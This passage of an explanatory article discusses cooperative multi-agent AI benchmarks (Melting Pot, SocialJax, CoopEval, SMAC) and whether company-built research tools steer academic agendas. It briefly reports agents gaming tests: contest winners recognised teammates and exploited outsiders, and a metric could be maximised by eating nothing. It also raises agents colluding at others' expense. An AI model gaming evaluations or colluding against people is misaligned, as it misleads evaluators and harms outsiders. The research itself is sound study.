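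Even at the lower figure of 50 times the speed, a six-day training run finishes in about three hours, so a doctoral student with one GPU can try an idea in the morning and revise it that afternoon.

In its summary of Akbir Khan's grant, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) mentions a rewrite of Melting Pot scenarios that needs less compute, but describes it as independent work and does not name it. CAIF's connection to this work is therefore smaller than its grant list might suggest. The rewrite may be part of JaxMARL, a 2024 suite that Khan co-wrote, which includes two social dilemmas, Coins and STORM. Guo and colleagues describe JaxMARL as mainly designed for purely cooperative tasks, which left a need for SocialJax.

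The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, supported SocialJax. Leibo was one of SocialJax's six authors, so at least one of Melting Pot's creators helped outsiders build a partial replacement for it.

### What the faster version gained and lost

Cheap training allowed Guo and colleagues to try degrees of sharing between those of the selfish and prosocial agents in DeepMind's baselines. Each agent keeps a proportion *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other players:

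*U*ᵢ = *s* × *r*ᵢ + ((1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)) × Σⱼ *r*ⱼ, summed over all players *j* other than *i*

- *U*ᵢ is the reward from which agent *i* learns.
- *r*ᵢ is the reward it earns in the game.
- *n* is the number of players.

They varied the weight an agent places on another player's reward relative to its own. In seven-player Clean Up, a weight of one half means that each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the other six.

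| Weight on another player's reward | Average return in Clean Up |
|---|---|
| 0 (entirely selfish) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 |
| 1 (everything shared) | 970 |

Partial sharing did better than complete sharing, probably because an agent that keeps some of its own reward can still learn which of its actions led to it. The results at 0.5 and 0.75 varied considerably between training runs, however, and the best degree of sharing depended on the game. In the open version of Commons Harvest, returns were highest when agents shared all their reward, because a single greedy player can destroy a patch of apples for everyone.

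Guo and colleagues also checked that their rewritten games were still social dilemmas by mixing cooperative and selfish agents in different proportions and recording how well each type did. In Clean Up, selfish agents did better than cooperators only when enough others were cleaning, since apples needed at least three cooperators to grow. Guo and colleagues call this temptation to be selfish when others cooperate "greed". In Commons Harvest they found "fear", where an agent does better by being selfish if others already are, but by cooperating if everyone else cooperates.

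For each game, they added a direct measure of cooperative behaviour, such as the number of river squares that agents cleaned. This makes up for some of the weaknesses of Melting Pot's score, which counts only the focal agents' reward. But the added measures can also mislead. In Commons Harvest, the measure is the number of apples left on the map, so agents can score highly by eating none.

The main thing SocialJax loses is Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners. These background agents are networks that were trained on Melting Pot's images and maps, and SocialJax changes both. SocialJax's Prisoner's Dilemma game also has four players instead of eight. Running the original held-out test at JAX speed would require training new background agents and checking each one, which was the most laborious part of building Melting Pot. The suite is therefore much harder to replace for researchers who want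 its test than for those who only want its games.

### Alternatives for language-model agents

Researchers who study language models have more choice. Several other environments suit questions that the Concordia contest did not address, or addressed only in part:

| Environment | What the agents do | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| GovSim | Share a limited resource and discuss how much to take | Do norms emerge that stop the resource from running out? |
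| Welfare Diplomacy | Lead countries that can invest in welfare or conquest | Can an agent form stable coalitions with strangers without being exploited? |
| SOTOPIA | Talk in character, each with private goals | How well does an agent handle an everyday social encounter? |
| CoopEval | Play the same games under different rules | Which arrangements make cooperation last? |
| Cooperate to Compete | Strike private deals while racing to reach secret objectives | When do agents form and break alliances? |

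CAIF grants support work with two of these, GovSim and Welfare Diplomacy. Smith and colleagues cite SOTOPIA in their report on the Concordia contest, so the organisers knew of other ways to test social skills in conversation.

CoopEval differs most from DeepMind's suites. The contests compared agents under fixed rules to find the most cooperative ones, whereas Tewolde and his collaborators kept the agents the same and changed the rules. They reasoned that a company running an online marketplace can choose how agents make agreements there but usually can't choose which agents use it.

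Six language models played one another in five games and made more than 50,000 decisions. On the scale below, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The averages cover four social dilemmas.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once and know nothing about each other | 0.072 |
| Reputation with long histories | Players also see how their partner's past partners behaved, and those partners' partners | 0.227 |
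| Reputation | Players see their new partner's recent behaviour | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same players meet several times | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them, depending on who else does so | 0.695 |
| Contracting | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 0.801 |

Tewolde and his collaborators proved that if a game has an outcome that every player prefers to one of its equilibria, each of the four types of mechanism can turn the better outcome into an equilibrium.

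Conitzer and Oesterheld's game about quality levels shows how a contract does this. Two agents receive 9 each if both choose the top level of 7, but if only one drops to 6, it receives 10. Suppose they first agree that whoever chooses the lower level pays the other 2. An agent that drops to 6 then receives 8, and one that drops further gets even less, so both do best by staying at 7.

The large differences in practice suggest that language models understand some arrangements more easily than others. A contract states what each action will cost, whereas an agent given a partner's history has to work out what that history implies. Agents did worse with longer histories, and they expressed uncertainty about other players far more often in their reasoning under the reputation systems. Tewolde stresses that the study compares particular versions of each mechanism. Reputation might work much better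 in a marketplace with clear norms about what counts as bad behaviour.

Recent models consistently defected when they met only once, whether or not they reasoned before answering. In a simulation where successful models became more common over time, the average score fell to 0.021 without any mechanism but rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracting.

CoopEval's games are much simpler than Concordia's scenes, where agents may have to persuade a reluctant village elder or notice that a pub has closed. This makes CoopEval's results easier to interpret, because fixed rules determine the payoffs and no game master can misjudge them. But it also leaves open whether the same mechanisms would work in more complex settings. Tewolde hopes to extend the comparison to games that unfold over time and to markets run by agents. He also wants to study whether the mechanisms would help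 agents collude at other people's expense.

Cooperate to Compete also adds human opponents, which the contests lacked. In its experiments, people accepted a deal without making a counteroffer 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for language-model agents, and kept their word less reliably. An agent that has practised only with other language models may therefore be too trusting when it negotiates with a person.

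## Arguments for and against research tools built by companies

Academics who used Melting Pot or Concordia could change them, and many did, but they started from games, partner agents and software that Google DeepMind had designed. This can be seen as a partnership in which the company contributed expensive tools, CAIF contributed money and a charitable purpose, and researchers gained something they could not easily have built themselves. It can also be seen as the company setting the agenda, because researchers who accept a ready-made test also tend to accept its builders' view of which problems matter.

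Most of the facts fit both readings. They differ mainly over what academics would have studied without the suites, which nobody can observe.

### Why a shared tool can be a partnership

A benchmark is a public good, like the clean river in Clean Up. Everyone can use it once it exists, but whoever builds it bears the cost. Suppose a suite costs $1 million to build and is worth $50,000 to each of 40 research groups. It would create $2 million of value, but a group that built it alone would lose $950,000. In general, a suite is worth building if its total value to all groups exceeds its cost, but no group will build it alone unless its own gain exceeds that cost. A company that needs the suite for its own research may gain enough to justify the whole cost, and giving away copies then costs it little.

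Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that well-resourced institutions can pay to collect and label datasets, which makes it easier for everyone else to take part. CAIF, which had only about three employees in 2022, gained years of engineering it had not paid for.

A common test also makes results easier to compare. Trivedi and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a general benchmark for cooperation in mixed-motive situations. Research on purely cooperative agents shows how confusing results can be without agreed procedures. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022. Papers reported very different scores for the same algorithm, QMIX, in the same simulated battle. Some of the gap remained even between papers that used the same software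 version and training time. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

Researchers who choose their own tests can choose ones that suit their methods, perhaps without meaning to. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) calls this "rigging the lottery" and gives reinforcement learning as an example of a field where it can happen. Contest organisers remove most of that freedom when they fix the scenarios and run every entry themselves.

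The contest's organisers described Melting Pot for NeurIPS as "a clear benchmark to drive progress on Cooperative AI". The Cooperative AI Foundation said it wanted the 2023 contest to reduce "financial and technical barriers" for researchers from varied backgrounds.

Because the suites had an open licence, academics who disagreed with DeepMind's choices could change the code. Leibo and colleagues also published instructions for extending Melting Pot. A company mainly interested in control would have had reason to keep the background agents on its own servers and restrict or charge for access.

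Some evidence suggests that collaborations between companies and universities produce good research. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which their joint papers were more likely than others to yield novel and important knowledge. This may partly reflect selection, since companies can choose to work with academics who were already doing promising research.

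Finally, research that doesn't follow a company's agenda usually follows someone else's. According to Koch and colleagues, government funders introduced benchmarking to machine learning after a slump in the 1980s to get a better idea of what their grants were achieving. A public funder that picks a benchmark also steers research, though it answers to different people than a company does.

### How a company could steer a field without giving orders

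The argument that company-built tools set the research agenda rests on general research about benchmarks, datasets and industry funding. None of the studies below was designed to examine Melting Pot or Concordia, so applying their findings to these tools requires some inference.

One argument against company-built tools is that they make some research easier to publish than other research, even if nobody at the company discourages the alternatives. A doctoral student who uses an established suite gets working games, earlier results to beat and reviewers who recognise the test. A student who thinks the suite tests the wrong thing has to build another test, explain why it is valid and run competing methods on it before studying the original question.

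Peer review can widen the gap. Dehghani and colleagues, all of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe reviewers who criticise papers for omitting a familiar benchmark, whether or not it suits the research. They checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE, a collection of eight language tests. Seven of those tests involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which favours models designed to do that. A different but equally sensible collection might have encouraged other designs.

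DeepMind's staff presumably do some of this reviewing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta among the 20 organisations with the most accepted papers.

The choice of tasks also affects which model ranks first. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks, and recalculated the ranking for each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks. The same scores produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orderings of the leading models, depending on which tasks were selected.

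The organisers of the 2023 contest chose four substrates from DeepMind's suite of more than 50. They also kept DeepMind's score, so teams could not earn credit for showing that their agents treated strangers well.

An open licence only partly resolves this concern, because an altered version does not come with the original's reputation, published results or maintainers. If a university group released a version of Melting Pot with a fairer score, reviewers could still ask for results from the original. The company may also benefit from openness, because outsiders find errors, test ideas and learn to use its software, and it may later hire some of them.

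### How concentrated is influence over AI research?

Koch and colleagues measured how widely researchers share the same datasets. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue that linked machine-learning papers to the datasets they used, and concentrated on 2015 to 2020. For each type of task, such as recognising faces, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known from studies of income:

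*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

- *x*ᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset *i*.
- *n* is the number of datasets.
- *x̄* is the average number of uses per dataset.

They then multiplied *G* by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. A result of 0 means researchers used every dataset equally often, and 1 means they used only one. By 2020 the median was 0.60, the value a field would have if its researchers used four datasets 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each field, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though the trend was weaker in language research.

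They also traced 43,140 uses of datasets to the institutions that introduced them. Twelve institutions, including both universities and companies, accounted for more than half of these uses, so the figure shows concentration among elite institutions rather than corporate control in particular.

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration is healthy, because a benchmark is useful only if enough people adopt it. They also argue that benchmarks give powerful institutions a way to shape research agendas, but say that testing this claim was beyond the scope of their study. Two of the four authors worked at Google Research.

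Company money is another possible channel. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. They could not establish the funding of another 118, so the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29%, if none of those 118 had such funding, to 73%, if all of them did. When they also counted past employment and funding during graduate study, 84% of those with known histories had some financial tie to such companies.

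Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which funded research partly to improve its image and draw attention away from the dangers of smoking. They concede that the comparison is imperfect and that technology companies have faced nothing like the litigation that exposed the tobacco companies' intentions. Their argument does not depend on intent, however, because applicants who expect a funder to prefer some questions may adjust their proposals without being asked. The study measures how common financial ties to technology companies were at four elite universities, but not whether professors with such ties chose different questions.

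*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) uses more recent data from a wider range of research. It analyses about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and identifies funders mainly from the papers' acknowledgements.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of papers with industry funding, 2020 | 11% |
| Share of papers with industry funding, 2022 | 9% |
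| Industry-funded papers that became highly cited, 2018–2022 | 12% |
| Papers with only other funding that became highly cited | 4% |
| Papers with no recorded funding that became highly cited | 2% |

Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. This may be because the field pays most attention to work that companies support, but it could also be because companies are good at picking strong researchers, or because expensive experiments attract citations whoever funds them. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, where both contests took place, because the database did not cover it.

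The contests show how crude such a measure can be. Trivedi and colleagues thank both Google DeepMind and CAIF for sponsoring the Melting Pot contest, so their report might well count as industry-funded, even though CAIF made the largest published payment. If DeepMind influenced researchers through the contests, it did so mainly with software, staff time and prestige, which studies of grants do not measure.

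### ImageNet and StarCraft

Earlier benchmarks show both what a shared test can achieve and how it can go wrong. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs assembled by a university team, is perhaps the clearest success. Entrants in its annual contest wrote programs to identify the objects in new photographs. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto left the right label out of its five best guesses for about 15% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The result was easy to understand and hard to dispute, and it helped persuade computer vision researchers, most of whom had not been using deep learning, to switch to it.

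A shared test made that possible by letting a small group prove the worth of an unfashionable method without first convincing its critics. Despite their criticism, Dehghani and colleagues credit common benchmarks with "incredible progress" across machine learning. But researchers later found that about 6% of the images in one of ImageNet's test sets were mislabeled, enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

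The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019, had a more troubled history. It uses battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each learning agent controls one soldier. The agents share a reward, see only what is near their soldiers and must defeat an army controlled by the game. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) expressed the hope that SMAC would become "a standard benchmark", as DeepMind later hoped Melting Pot would. SMAC largely succeeded. By 2022 it had over 600 citations, and many papers on cooperative agents tested their methods in only one environment.

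Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, then showed that much of the benchmark did not require the skill it was supposed to test. They trained agents that could not see the battlefield. Each was given only the identity of the soldier it controlled and the time elapsed, so it could only learn a schedule of moves. These agents did worse overall than agents that could see, but they won just as often on several maps, and the method failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. The armies had the same soldiers and starting positions every time, so a memorised routine could work well.

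The choice of maps could also change the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original results on 14 maps, where QMIX clearly beat an older algorithm called VDN. When they kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, the performance gap disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster. Six was a typical number of maps for a published paper, so an author could have reported either result without breaking convention.

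Ellis and colleagues repaired the benchmark by randomising the soldiers and their starting positions in each battle. Their version, SMACv2, gives agents with memory a large advantage. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) nevertheless concludes that a benchmark could require agents to use past observations even more. Abel and Storkey (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, found that agents without memory still matched those with it in over half the scenarios they examined from popular cooperative benchmarks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StarCraft+*, still describe the StarCraft challenge as widely used, three years after Ellis and colleagues published their criticism.

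The history of SMAC complicates the argument about companies because academics led both the original work and the repair. Although SMAC ran on an interface released by DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, a field can narrow around a flawed test without any company wanting it to. Mikayel Samvelyan, the first author of the original benchmark, helped with the repair, and the reanalysis of the maps was possible because the original team had published its raw data.

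Melting Pot avoided SMAC's most obvious weakness by testing agents with unfamiliar partners, which makes a memorised routine less useful. But the winners of the 2023 contest found another shortcut by recognising their teammates and exploiting everyone else. When such shortcuts are discovered, researchers need to be able to change the test or abandon it easily.

### Four tests for telling the readings apart

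A company can set a field's agenda through a tool only if the company's definition of success persists and researchers have some reason to keep using the tool. They might not hear about its faults, switching might be difficult, or funding might go to those who keep using it. Each condition suggests something to check.

| Test | Expected in a partnership | Expected if the company sets the agenda | Relevant fact |
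|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the definition of success? | Academics and the charity can revise the score | The company's measure survives their objections | The organisers kept DeepMind's score in 2023, then set a new one jointly in 2024 |
| Do unfavourable results appear in print? | Organisers publish the tool's failures | Failures stay private or receive little attention | DeepMind employees co-wrote a report that criticised the winning agents' treatment of outsiders |
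| Is leaving cheap? | Researchers can switch and still publish | Switching means losing important parts of the test | Outsiders rebuilt several games but not their trained background agents |
| Does funding follow the tool? | Grants support good questions, whatever the software | Grants favour users of the company's tool | Grants that mention a DeepMind suite make up about 4% of the money in CAIF's published lists |

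None of these tests is decisive, and each can mislead. A group may have the right to change a score but little practical power to do so if half its members work for the company that wrote the software. A new score can also keep an old assumption, as the 2024 ranking did by relying on agents' own returns. A change that the charity or the academics wanted and the company opposed would be the clearest evidence of shared control, but no such dispute appears in the published reports.

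Admitting that a contest had a poor scoring rule does a company little harm and may even improve its reputation for honesty, but evidence that its commercial products cooperate worse than a competitor's would be more embarrassing. The Concordia contest could not have produced such evidence, because every agent ran on Google's Gemma 2. A more demanding test would compare several companies' models, with a commitment in advance to publish the results whatever they were. Without that commitment, outsiders cannot know whether less welcome results went unpublished.

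If researchers can easily stop using a company's tools, the reason may have little to do with partnership. If a suite never became standard, researchers lose little by ignoring it, and the company would have failed to set the research agenda even if it had wanted to.

Funding is easier to count, but the totals can mislead. CAIF could give nothing to users of DeepMind's software and still follow priorities that DeepMind's researchers had helped to write in the 2020 agenda. A fair comparison would measure how much money a similar funder without ties to the company gave to the same tools and topics. Researchers also respond to rewards other than grants. The contest organisers invited top performers to co-author the report, which may matter more to a doctoral student than a share of the prize money.
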